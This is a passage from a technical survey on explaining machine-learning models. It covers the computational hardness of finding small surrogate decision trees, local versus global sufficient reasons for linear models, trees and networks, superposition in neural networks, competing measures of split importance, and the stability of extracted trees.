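The size of a fitted tree may also depend more on the limit its builder set than on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees to have up to 1,024 leaves. VIPER had already balanced a pole perfectly with one split, yet the trees for this task grew far larger than necessary. For MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the trees never exceeded 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. For two simulated walking and running tasks, trees at the limit still scored much worse than the networks they imitated.

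### The difficulty of finding the smallest tree

A tree can also have more leaves than its predictions require. If it splits on age first and then on missed payments in both branches, with the same answers each time, removing the age split halves the number of leaves without changing any prediction. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the smallest equivalent of a tree within a depth limit. In many ensembles of shallow trees built with AdaBoost, an older boosting method, it removed more than 15% of the leaves without changing any prediction or probability.

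Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can do this for every tree in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Checking whether two trees always agree is much easier, because a program can compare their leaves pair by pair.

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a forest is also NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. A small tree can check one clause. For $k$ clauses, the forest contains one such tree per clause and $k-1$ trees that always vote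 "no", so the majority votes "yes" only when all the clauses hold. A single leaf labelled "no" matches this forest exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause. A fast way to check the match would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Allowing some disagreement does not remove the difficulty. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* that even when a tree with $s$ leaves is known to reproduce a model, it is hard to find a tree with $s$ leaves that agrees with the model on all but a small fixed share of inputs. This holds even for an algorithm that can query the model freely. Their proof translates graphs (points joined by lines) into models. The smallest tree for such a model grows with the smallest set of points that touches every line, and finding that set is a well-known hard problem.

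Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, showed that the problem stays hard if the tree may have twice as many leaves as necessary, or any other fixed multiple. They also list earlier results for algorithms that learn from a fixed set of labelled cases and cannot query the model. The results rest on different assumptions:

| Task | What is hard | Assumption |
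|---|---|---|
| Shrink one tree without changing its answers | Finding the smallest tree | P ≠ NP |
| Replace a forest with one exact tree | Finding the smallest tree, or checking a match | P ≠ NP |
| Approximate a model using queries | Coming within any fixed multiple of the smallest size | NP ≠ RP |
| Approximate a model using queries | Coming within a multiple that grows almost as fast as a power of the smallest size | No randomised algorithm solves SAT in quasipolynomial time |
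| Learn from fixed cases | Coming within a multiple that grows as a power of the smallest size, or faster | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Learn from fixed cases | Coming within a quasipolynomial multiple | A version of the Set Cover problem is hard to approximate |

NP ≠ RP is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because it also rules out fast algorithms that make random choices. SAT is the general form of 3-SAT, and quasipolynomial growth is faster than any fixed power but much slower than exponential. The results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are no longer supported, because OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The 2023 paper's remark that even a subexponential algorithm for the query problem is unlikely also depended on SAT having no subexponential algorithm.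 The results that assume only P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP are unaffected.

All these results concern the worst case, so many practical problems may still be solvable exactly, as Vidal and colleagues' small forests were. The distribution of inputs also matters. Koch and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 algorithm that queries the model and finds a tree of the required size in almost polynomial time when the features are yes-or-no and every combination of them is equally likely.

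## Parameter count and the difficulty of global explanation

A rule that compares two features needs only two weights and a threshold, yet a tree with ordinary splits needs 50 leaves to match it on 99% of inputs. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the size of a faithful tree, though people commonly use it to judge how hard a model is to understand. Some researchers have found nearly the opposite, that certain very simple models are harder to explain as a whole than one prediction at a time. Their finding is about how much a computer has to calculate, whereas the common use of parameter count is about how much a person can remember.

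### Molnar's memory argument

Christoph Molnar states the usual view in *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his textbook on explaining machine learning models. He writes that a model with more than a handful of parameters probably won't fit in an average person's short-term memory. His example is a linear model with five features, whose fitted surface lies in a space with too many dimensions to picture.

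The argument depends on three assumptions: that understanding a model globally means having all of it in mind at once, that memory holds only a few items, and that each parameter is one item.

Molnar takes the idea of comprehending a whole model at once from Lipton, but a person can use pencil and paper to pass Lipton's simulatability test. Paper helps less with seeing how the parts of a model combine, because a reader has to think about several parts together to notice that one changes the effect of another. Molnar says that people usually look at a model in parts, such as the weights of a linear model or the splits of a tree, and he thinks understanding at this level is more realistic. He also gives an example of a weight that looks wrong when read alone. A model of house prices that uses both floor area and number of rooms may give rooms a negative weight, because among houses of equal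 size buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms.

Short-term memory holds only a few items, but what counts as an item depends on what a person already knows. Someone who recognizes the years 1945 and 1989 in the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 1, 9, 8, 9 has two items to remember instead of eight. A loan officer may likewise remember a combination of five features as one familiar type of borrower. A limit on items therefore doesn't translate into a fixed limit on parameters.

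The weakest assumption is that each parameter is one item. Suppose a model has a million yes-or-no features, gives each a weight of 1, and answers "yes" if the total is at least 500,000. It has a million and one parameters, but one sentence describes it completely.

A model with one parameter can also be impossible to summarise. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a string of 1,024 zeros and ones can record any model's yes-or-no answers to all of them. Putting a binary point in front of the string turns it into a single number. A model with this number as its only parameter can look up the right digit for each input, and so reproduce any pattern of answers, even a random one. Nobody builds models this way, but the example shows that a parameter count doesn't measure how much information each parameter contains or how much of it is repeated in other parameters.

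A more careful version of the argument compares the size of the model with the size of its explanation. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on research into the inner workings of neural networks, points out that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. It says that such a model's behaviour is unlikely to be reducible to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If it were, the commentary adds, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

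Counting supports part of this. There are $2^{8000}$ possible texts of 1,000 bytes and vastly more possible terabyte files, so most terabyte files have no exact 1,000-byte description. However, training does not pick weights at random, and the model with a million equal weights shows that a large file can contain a simple rule. An explanation also doesn't have to include everything. But according to the commentary, a short summary tends to lose the unusual cases, where the risks often are, and surrogate trees have the same problem in rare regions of the input space.

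### A linear model with four weights

The case for the opposite view starts with a model that nearly meets Molnar's standard. Suppose four features are each 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the model answers "yes" when

$$5x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 \ge 6$$

It has five parameters, counting the threshold.

When all four features are on, the total is 11 and the answer is "yes". If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay on, the total is at least 8 whatever happens to the other two, so these two features are a sufficient reason for the answer. No single feature is enough, since $x_1$ alone guarantees only 5. The smallest sufficient reason for this prediction has two features.

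In general, write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in a set $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The set $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the answer to $x$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

and it is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every $x$ as well.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a smallest local sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time for any linear model, however many features it has. An algorithm calculates how much fixing each feature at its current value helps preserve the answer in the worst case. It then fixes features in descending order of that amount until changes to the others cannot alter the answer. With all features on, the amounts are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and fixing the first two is enough.

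Globally, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not enough. If $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off, the total can be anywhere from 5 to 8, depending on the other two. Adding $x_3$ to the set does not help either, because when only $x_1$ among the first three is on, the total is 5 without $x_4$ and 6 with it. All four features are needed:

| Feature | Weight | Settings of the other three in which it decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
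| $x_1$ | 5 | 6 of 8 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 2 of 8 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 2 of 8 |

Since $x_4$ adds only 1, it can decide the answer only when the other features contribute exactly 5, either as 5 alone or as 3 + 2. If the other weights were 6, 4 and 2, their total would always be even and could never be 5. The feature $x_4$ would then never affect an answer, even though its weight and the threshold had not changed. A person therefore cannot tell from a feature's weight alone whether it ever affects the model's answer.

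The table also shows that $x_2$ decides the answer no more often than $x_4$, despite having three times the weight. $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are interchangeable, and the model "$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ is at least 3" gives the same answer on all 16 inputs. An accurate global explanation is that $x_1$ has two votes, each of the others has one, and a "yes" takes three votes. This explanation fits easily in short-term memory, but deriving it from the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 takes some calculation.

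### From four weights to many

The subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. With three numbers there are eight combinations to check, and each additional number doubles the count.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses subset-sum to prove that two global questions about linear models are coNP-complete: whether a given set of features is a global sufficient reason, and whether there is one with at most a given number of features. When the answer to a coNP problem is "no", a short piece of evidence can always prove it. In the example, showing that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not enough takes only two inputs that agree on those features and get different answers. Showing that a set is enough may require ruling out every such pair. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in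 coNP, and like subset-sum they have no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP.

Bassan and colleagues present this as support for an intuition from Molnar's book, that the weights of a linear model can explain its individual decisions but may not explain its overall behaviour. Molnar's remark about memory, by contrast, suggests that small models are the ones people can understand globally.

### Why trees and networks go the other way

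Bassan and colleagues found that for decision trees and neural networks, the smallest global sufficient reason is easier to compute than the smallest local one, even though a global reason has to work for every input.

This is because there is only one global sufficient reason that cannot be shortened, while a single input can have many such local reasons. With all features on in the four-weight model, there are four: $x_1$ with any one of the others, or the other three without $x_1$. In the worst case, the number of these local reasons grows exponentially with the number of features. A global sufficient reason must include every feature that can change the answer for at least one input when all the others stay fixed. It can omit all the remaining features together, because changing them one after another never changes the answer. Testing the features one at a time, in any order, therefore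 always gives the same set.

In a decision tree, each of these tests is quick. A tree for the four-weight model has eight leaves, four for each answer. A set of features is globally sufficient if every "yes" leaf differs from every "no" leaf on at least one feature in the set. Checking this takes 16 comparisons here, and at most 250,000 for a tree with 1,000 leaves. The set $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ is not sufficient, because one "yes" leaf and one "no" leaf have the same values of all three features.

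The local question about the same tree is a puzzle with many possible solutions. To guarantee a "yes" when all features are on, a set of features has to rule out all four "no" leaves:

- one leaf requires $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$
- one requires $x_1$ or $x_2$
- one requires $x_1$ or $x_3$
- one requires $x_1$ or $x_4$

The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ meets all four requirements. Finding the smallest set that meets every requirement is a well-known hard problem when there are hundreds of leaves and features, and Barceló and colleagues list the task as NP-complete for decision trees.

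Both the local and global questions are harder for neural networks. Even checking one candidate set is coNP-complete, and the local question also requires a search through exponentially many candidates. The global question requires only one check per feature, which a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, could attempt.

Bassan and colleagues compared five questions in all. Each cell below gives the difficulty of the local version and then the global one:

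| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the answer? | fast / fast | fast / hard | hard / hard |
| What is the smallest set that does? | hard / fast | fast / hard | harder / hard |
| Is this feature redundant? | hard / fast | hard / hard | harder / hard |
| Is this feature necessary? | fast / fast | fast / fast | fast / hard |
| How often do these features keep the answer the same? | fast / fast | counting / counting | counting / counting |

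"Fast" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-complete or coNP-complete. "Harder" means complete for a class that most researchers believe lies above both NP and coNP. "Counting" means complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and researchers believe these complete problems are even more difficult.

The gap between local and global explanation thus depends on the question as well as the model. Testing whether a feature is necessary for one prediction of a neural network only requires switching the feature and running the network again. The global version, testing whether switching it would change the prediction for every input, is difficult because it is coNP-complete.

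### Simple models compared with large ones

For the first three questions in the table, the global version is coNP-complete for both linear models and neural networks, so these results do not make a linear model harder to explain globally than a network. Bassan and colleagues note that adding hidden layers makes the local versions of these questions harder but leaves the global versions in the same complexity class. A linear model has a large advantage over a network in explaining one prediction, but by this measure it loses most of that advantage in explaining the whole model.

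Comparisons with trees also need care, because the time for each task is measured against the size of the model. A linear model with 21 parameters can test whether at least 10 of 20 features are on, but the equivalent decision tree has 352,716 leaves. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of that tree still has a very large tree to process. The tree already lists the answer for every case, while anyone explaining the linear model has to work those answers out. Having few parameters makes the linear model easier to store and a single prediction easier to calculate, but it does not reduce the number of cases that a global explanation has to cover.

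### Two linear models and a few trees

Barceló and colleagues began this line of research by proposing a formal way to compare the interpretability of different kinds of models. They call one kind more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its individual predictions more easily. Besides sufficient reasons, they considered the smallest change that would reverse a prediction and the number of ways to complete a partly specified input that lead to a "yes". Decision trees did better than neural networks on all three questions. Linear models did better than networks on two, since counting the completions is as hard for a linear model as for a network. Neither trees nor linear models were more interpretable than the other overall. These results mostly match common opinion, but they do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most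 definitions refer to human understanding.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the measure to ensembles and found that combining just two linear models can make explanation hard. For example, suppose one model outputs "yes" when $5x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ is at least 6, another outputs "yes" when it is at most 6, and the ensemble outputs "yes" only when both do, so the total must be exactly 6. If all features are off, the output is "no". Checking whether this single prediction would stay "no" whatever the features were means checking whether any subset of the weights adds up to 6, which is the subset-sum problem.

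Finding the smallest sufficient reason for an ensemble of just five linear models is in the same higher complexity class as finding one for a neural network. Shrinking the models in an ensemble does not help in general, because ensembles with an unlimited number of very small models are still hard to explain.

An ensemble of only a few decision trees is easier to explain. The algorithms examine combinations of one leaf from each tree, so $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each take roughly $m^k$ steps. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 500 trees with ten leaves each have $10^{500}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Using fewer trees does not make the smallest sufficient reason easy to find, since finding it is already hard for one tree.

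Parameter count gives the wrong ranking of difficulty here. Two linear models with 100 features each have 202 parameters in total, while three trees with 100 leaves each have about 600 thresholds and leaf values. Yet only the trees have a general guarantee that most of these questions can be answered quickly. The 2025 paper studies only local questions, so it does not show that an ensemble of linear models is harder to explain globally than locally.

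### How far the worst cases reach

Hardness results describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they don't apply to a truly tiny model. A computer can check all 16 inputs of the four-weight model instantly, and the roughly one million inputs of a model with 20 yes-or-no features in moments. The global question is therefore easy when the features are yes-or-no and the number of parameters is small enough to meet Molnar's standard.

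Larger linear models can also be easy to analyze if their weights have few digits. With 50 binary features and whole-number weights between 1 and 100, a model has more than $10^{15}$ possible inputs but at most 5,001 possible totals. A program can answer the subset-sum question by adding the features one at a time and keeping a list of the totals they can reach. The 2025 paper describes similar algorithms for counting and for computing Shapley values in a single linear model. The difficult cases have both many features and weights with many digits.

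Someone reading a model would normally round such weights to two or three digits. The rounded model could be easy to analyse but give a different answer from the original when a total is very close to the threshold. The exact problem is hard largely because of these close cases, which a reader may be happy to ignore.

Approximation removes much of the remaining difficulty. In the four-weight model, fixing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and choosing $x_4$ at random keeps the answer the same 87.5% of the time. Calculating such a percentage exactly is #P-complete for linear models in general, but 10,000 random trials would estimate this one with a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. Surrogate trees are also approximations, so they can succeed where exact analysis is infeasible. Random trials can't prove that a feature never matters, because they will almost certainly miss a feature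 that affects the answer for only one input in $10^{15}$.

A global sufficient reason is also rather uninformative, because it lists the features that can ever affect the output but not how or how often they do. For the four-weight model, the list contains all four features, which is much less informative than the rule about votes. A model that adds up many features will often have a global sufficient reason that contains nearly all of them. Even when a tree's global reason is quick to compute, it may list 300 features.

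So the models that are hard for people to understand may not be the ones that are hard for computers to analyze. A computer can easily compare all the leaves of a 1,000-leaf tree, but few people could describe the tree. The complexity results matter most when someone needs a guarantee, for example that a lender's model never uses a protected characteristic. They matter much less for whether a loan officer can understand the model's main rules.

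### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so OpenAI's refutation of it in October 2026 does not affect them. Whether P equals NP is still open, as Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The hypothesis held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. OpenAI's algorithm takes time

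$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

multiplied by a polynomial, and this exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents.

Neither discovery makes large linear models easier to explain. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for subset-sum, because translating a subset-sum problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best subset-sum algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is easy for 50 weights (about 34 million steps) but infeasible for 200 (about $10^{30}$).

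Even for 3-SAT, there is no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The refutation weakens the case for one of the results about tree ensembles. For $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each, the known algorithms take about $m^k$ steps, so ten trees with 100 leaves each need $10^{20}$. An algorithm that took $2^k \times m^2$ steps would need only about ten million. Bassan and colleagues rule out any algorithm of this kind, in which the number of trees affects a separate factor but not the power of $m$. They assume FPT ≠ W[1], which means that no algorithm of this kind exists for finding $k$ points in a network that are all connected to one another.

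Researchers have lost one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], which the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied, but they have not found it to be false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, treats it as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many of the limits once derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider has also proposed a new hypothesis about connected points in a grid that would imply FPT ≠ W[1] and that the new algorithms are not known to contradict.

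*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns instead to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows 3-SAT algorithms that are only slightly faster than exponential. Many of the old limits still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

### Several features in one unit

Neural networks give another reason to doubt parameter counts. A network with few units, or neurons, may have to use each one for several purposes, which researchers call superposition. A larger network could give each purpose its own unit and leave most of the possible connections at zero.

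A small invented network shows the difference. It has to pass on three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, using only two units between its inputs and outputs. It can do this by giving each feature its own combination of values:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C only | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the two units by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. When only one feature is present, this gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, each comes out as 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel and all three outputs are 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

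Unit 1 responds positively to one feature and negatively to the other two, so no single label describes it well. A network with three units could use one unit for each feature. It would have 50% more weights (18 instead of 12), but a person could understand it at a glance because 12 of the 18 would be zero and the rest would all be 1.

AI Frontiers reports that units in real image networks often respond to several unrelated features. It also describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated a unit seemed to follow a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tried another dataset. Superposition would explain both findings. But the commentary suggests that a network's calculations may not correspond to a neat set of human concepts, in which case adding units would not make the calculations readable.

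Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition after training. They translate a network's internal activity into a new set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. According to the commentary, they have been hard to make reliable. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including a test in which they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

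This is evidence against one way of translating a dense network, but it does not settle whether a network trained from the start with most of its weights at zero would be easier to read. Such a network could be harder to summarise as a whole, even if every unit had a clear meaning. A reader can easily remember three labelled units, but a million would pose Molnar's problem again, with units instead of parameters.

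## Which rules count as most important, and how stable they are

Yang and colleagues designed interpretation trees to show a model's "most important decision rules", which people usually look for near the top of the tree. But the most important rule can mean the one that covers the most cases, changes the output the most, comes first in the tree, or lowers fidelity the most when removed. In a small tree, these can be four different rules.

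### Four meanings on one tree

Suppose a lender's model gives 1,000 applicants risk scores from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone who scores above 50. This surrogate tree copies it exactly:

```
Ever bankrupt?
├─ yes: 90   (200 applicants)
└─ no:  Missed a payment?
        ├─ yes: 60   (100)
        └─ no:  Fraud warning on file?
                ├─ yes: 100   (10)
                └─ no:  Owns a home?
                        ├─ yes: 20   (450)
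                        └─ no:  30   (240)
```

Of the 200 bankrupt applicants, 180 have also missed a payment. Only applicants in the group of 10 have fraud warnings, and only those in the group of 450 own homes. The average score is about 41. If someone deletes a rule, its applicants go on to the questions below it.

| Rule, in tree order | Applicants covered | Distance from average score | Decisions changed by deleting it |
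|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt: 90 | 200 | 49 | 20 |
| Missed a payment: 60 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Fraud warning: 100 | 10 | 59 | 10 |
| Owns a home: 20 | 450 | 21 | 0 |

The home rule covers the most people, the fraud rule changes the score the most, the bankruptcy rule comes first, and the missed-payment rule contributes the most to fidelity. Deleting the bankruptcy rule changes only 20 decisions because the other 180 bankrupt applicants would still be rejected for missed payments. But if the measure of fidelity is the average squared difference in scores, deleting the bankruptcy rule lowers fidelity the most (234, against 90 for the missed-payment rule).

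CART's gain combines coverage with the size of the change. At the root, the gain is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 61^2 \approx 595$ for bankruptcy, 564 for missed payments and 35 for fraud warnings. CART always chooses the split with the largest gain, so it splits on bankruptcy first. When both children of a split are leaves, the gain is also the squared error that merging them would add.

Split strength measures only how much the feature's own contribution changes. With Shapley values that use these 1,000 people as the reference population, a fraud warning has a strength of 60 at the root and bankruptcy has 46. GIRP would therefore split on the fraud warning first if it allowed groups as small as 10.

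In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) report each split's share of the total gain as an "explanation index". For bankruptcy, the index would be 76%. In a tree they extracted from a forest that predicts Boston house prices, one split had an index of 18.9%, but only 1.2% of the real houses fell on one side of it. Lu and Lee advise readers to check the share of real data too, because a split can account for much of a model's variation and still be of little use for understanding common cases.

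### Top splits and missing features

A feature's position in a tree can be arbitrary even when the tree copies a model perfectly. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that outputs "yes" only when two features are both on. A tree can split on either feature first. If each is on half the time, the root split lowers Gini impurity by 0.125 and the split below it by 0.25, so the second feature appears twice as important.

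The distortion grows with the number of features. If a rule requires all ten features to be on, the one at the root of the tree gets about 0.1% of the total gain and the one at the bottom gets about half, although all ten have the same role in the model. McTavish and colleagues grew three equivalent trees for a rule of this kind and found that the features' importance varied widely between them. Some features in the rule scored almost as low as two that were not part of it.

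A feature's position in the tree can also reflect how many possible split points it has. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that CART can favour features with many split points, such as age, which might have fifty compared with one for home ownership, because they have more chances to produce a large gain. Conditional inference trees reduce this bias by choosing the feature before the split point.

Even when a model relies on its tree's top feature, that feature may not cause the outcome. Bankruptcy may predict missed repayments because both follow from an unstable income. In that case, deleting a bankruptcy from someone's record would lower the predicted risk without making repayment more likely. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, a 2024 paper on business research, adds that many models can fit noisy data almost equally well. Explaining one of them therefore gives only one of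 several possible accounts of the data.

A feature missing from a tree may still matter to the model. Limiting the lender's tree to four leaves would remove home ownership, even though it affects the scores of 450 people. A feature can also be missing because the tree has already split on a closely correlated one.

### What it means to get the same tree

A tree-extraction method is stable if rerunning it on the same model with fresh samples produces the same tree. The model does not change, so any difference between the trees comes from the sampling.

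Two trees can make the same predictions but differ in structure. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) measures similarity in predictions and in structure separately. To compare structure, it gives each feature a weight of $1/d$ for every split on it at depth $d$, so splits near the root count more. For the two trees that need both features on, the weights are 1 and 0.5 in one tree and 0.5 and 1 in the other. The similarity is the sum of each feature's smaller weight divided by the sum of each feature's larger weight, which is $1/2$ here even though the trees always make the same predictions.

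Herbinger and colleagues instead use the Rand index, the share of pairs of cases on which two trees agree, meaning that both trees put the pair in one leaf or both separate it. The same two trees would score about 0.75. The number of leaves affects this index, so they compare only trees of equal size.

### Near-ties between splits

Suppose income and debt are closely correlated, so that a split on either one separates the model's answers almost equally well. The algorithm estimates the gain from each split using a sample and picks the split with the larger estimate, so chance may decide which one it uses. The splits below it can then change too, because splitting on income sends different people to each branch than splitting on debt.

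For example, suppose the better split leads by 0.001 and the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 0.3 per sample. With $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimated difference is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. At 1,000 samples this is about 0.0095, more than nine times the true lead, and the worse split wins about 46% of the time. Making the lead twice as large as the standard error takes

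$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.3}{0.001}\right)^2 = 360{,}000$$

queries. The worse split then wins about 2% of the time.

If a tree has 15 splits, and each independently has a 90% chance of coming out the same way again, the whole tree recurs only about one time in five.

Bastani and colleagues measured the problem on their diabetes forest. They extracted ten trees with each method, compared every pair node by node, and counted two nodes as equal only if they used the same feature and threshold. The table gives the average share of equal nodes:

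| Samples | Bastani and colleagues' trees | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Born-again trees hardly improved, because few of the extra cases reach their deep nodes. Sampling inside each node helped much more, but a third of the nodes still differed after a tenfold increase. This measure is strict, because two trees that make the same splits in a different order may have almost no matching nodes. Still, someone comparing two of these trees would have found many different rules for the same forest.

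### Querying until a split is clear

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, let the closeness of the splits determine the number of queries. At each node, their algorithm creates artificial cases by adding noise to the real ones that reach the node. It labels them with the black box and compares the leading split with every rival. It accepts a lead over one rival when

$$|\hat\Delta| > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

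where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference in gain, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation per sample, and $z_\alpha$ is the cutoff from the normal distribution for an accepted risk $\alpha$. The factor of 2 appears because the test asks whether a second, independent sample would give the same winner, and both samples vary. In the example with a lead of 0.001, a risk of 10% requires about 296,000 queries and a risk of 5% about 487,000.

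If the lead is too small, the algorithm estimates from the current result how many more samples it needs, draws them, and tests again. It adds up the risks from all the remaining rivals and drops those that are far behind. The user also caps the number of samples, because an exact tie would otherwise keep the algorithm sampling forever.

Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of extracted trees using a forest trained on simulated data with a nearly tree-shaped pattern. They extracted 100 five-level trees from this forest at each of three caps on the number of samples per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million. In related runs, the trees agreed with their forests on about 95% of cases, and raising the cap from 10,000 to a million barely changed this. A fidelity score would therefore not have revealed that the structure was unstable.

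The method was also applied to 836 people's answers to an 88-question survey for severe depression. With a limit of 500,000 samples per split, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. That tree uses at most five questions per person and matches the forest's predictions about 90% of the time. Some of its splits still reached that limit, probably because many questions and answers offer similar gains.

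### Knowledge distillation decision trees

Lu and Lee repeat the search for each important split instead of testing the best split's lead over the others. At each important node, their algorithm draws a new artificial sample about 100 times and finds the best split each time. It keeps the most common feature, then the most common threshold for that feature, before moving to the nodes below. This keeps a small variation at the root from growing into a large one further down. The repetition takes a lot of computation, so they use it only for the few splits that people will read and grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way.

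A split found by greedy search provably converges to the best split as the sample grows, if the inputs are drawn uniformly and there is a single best split. If two splits tie for best, the choice can keep switching between them, which is called split oscillation. In a simulation with nine splits, eight used the same feature every time and the other did so 97% of the time.

Near-ties are enough to make a tree unstable. Lu and Lee consider oscillation a minor concern because exact ties are rare and tied splits are equivalent, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. But a reader who wants to know whether the model uses income or debt can't treat the two as equivalent. Taking the most common choice also helps less when two splits are chosen almost equally often. If each sample has a 60% chance of choosing income, the majority of 100 samples will choose it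 about 97% of the time, but if the chance is 52%, the majority will choose it only about 65% of the time. Publishing these percentages next to each split would warn readers which choices were close, since the finished tree doesn't show this.

### Changes that more queries cannot fix

An interpretation tree can also vary because the contributions used to grow it vary. Herbinger and colleagues describe this instability as a major drawback of LIME. Using more altered copies of each case would reduce the random variation but not the variation caused by the choice of neighbourhood. To separate the effect of the sample of rows from the effect of the contributions, a user could grow trees from different samples of rows in one contribution matrix, then recompute the matrix for the same rows and grow the tree again.

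Retraining the black box can change the tree for a different reason, because the model itself has changed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that two equally accurate models may have different explanations for the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues held the forest fixed in their main test and left open how much the tree would change if the forest had been trained on another sample.

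Lu and Lee's housing example shows how large such differences can be. They extracted one tree from a forest and another from a support vector machine. Both trees relied on the neighbourhood's social status and the number of rooms, but the third main feature was air pollution in the forest's tree and crime in the other. Lu and Lee consider both explanations valid and suggest choosing between them according to a client's interests. This may be acceptable for exploring house prices, but someone who has to explain a particular model needs the tree extracted from that model. The main splits accounted for 74.5% of the total gain in the forest's tree but only 26.3% in the other, so the second tree's top features reveal much less about its model.

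Some methods give up some predictive power or detail to gain stability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) defines a distance between trees and uses it to train more stable ones. Across six healthcare applications, stability improved by 38% on average and predictive power fell by 4.6%. These trees predict real outcomes, so the loss could be different for surrogates. SIRUS, one of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared, grows a new forest on the black box's predictions and keeps only rules that recur in many of its trees, so it may leave out rare rules that matter. It limits thresholds to a few quantiles so that the same rule can recur exactly.

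Artificial representative trees, which an algorithm builds to resemble the trees in a forest, also seem to choose features consistently. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), they used almost the same features across different parts of the data, while ordinary decision trees varied much more. Both kinds of tree made equally stable predictions, so the ordinary trees' unstable structure would have mattered only to someone reading the rules.

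### When many trees are equally good

Unlimited samples would identify the best tree, but many others might be almost as good. Researchers call the set of all trees close to the best one a Rashomon set:

$$\{T : L(T) \le L(T^*) + \epsilon\}$$

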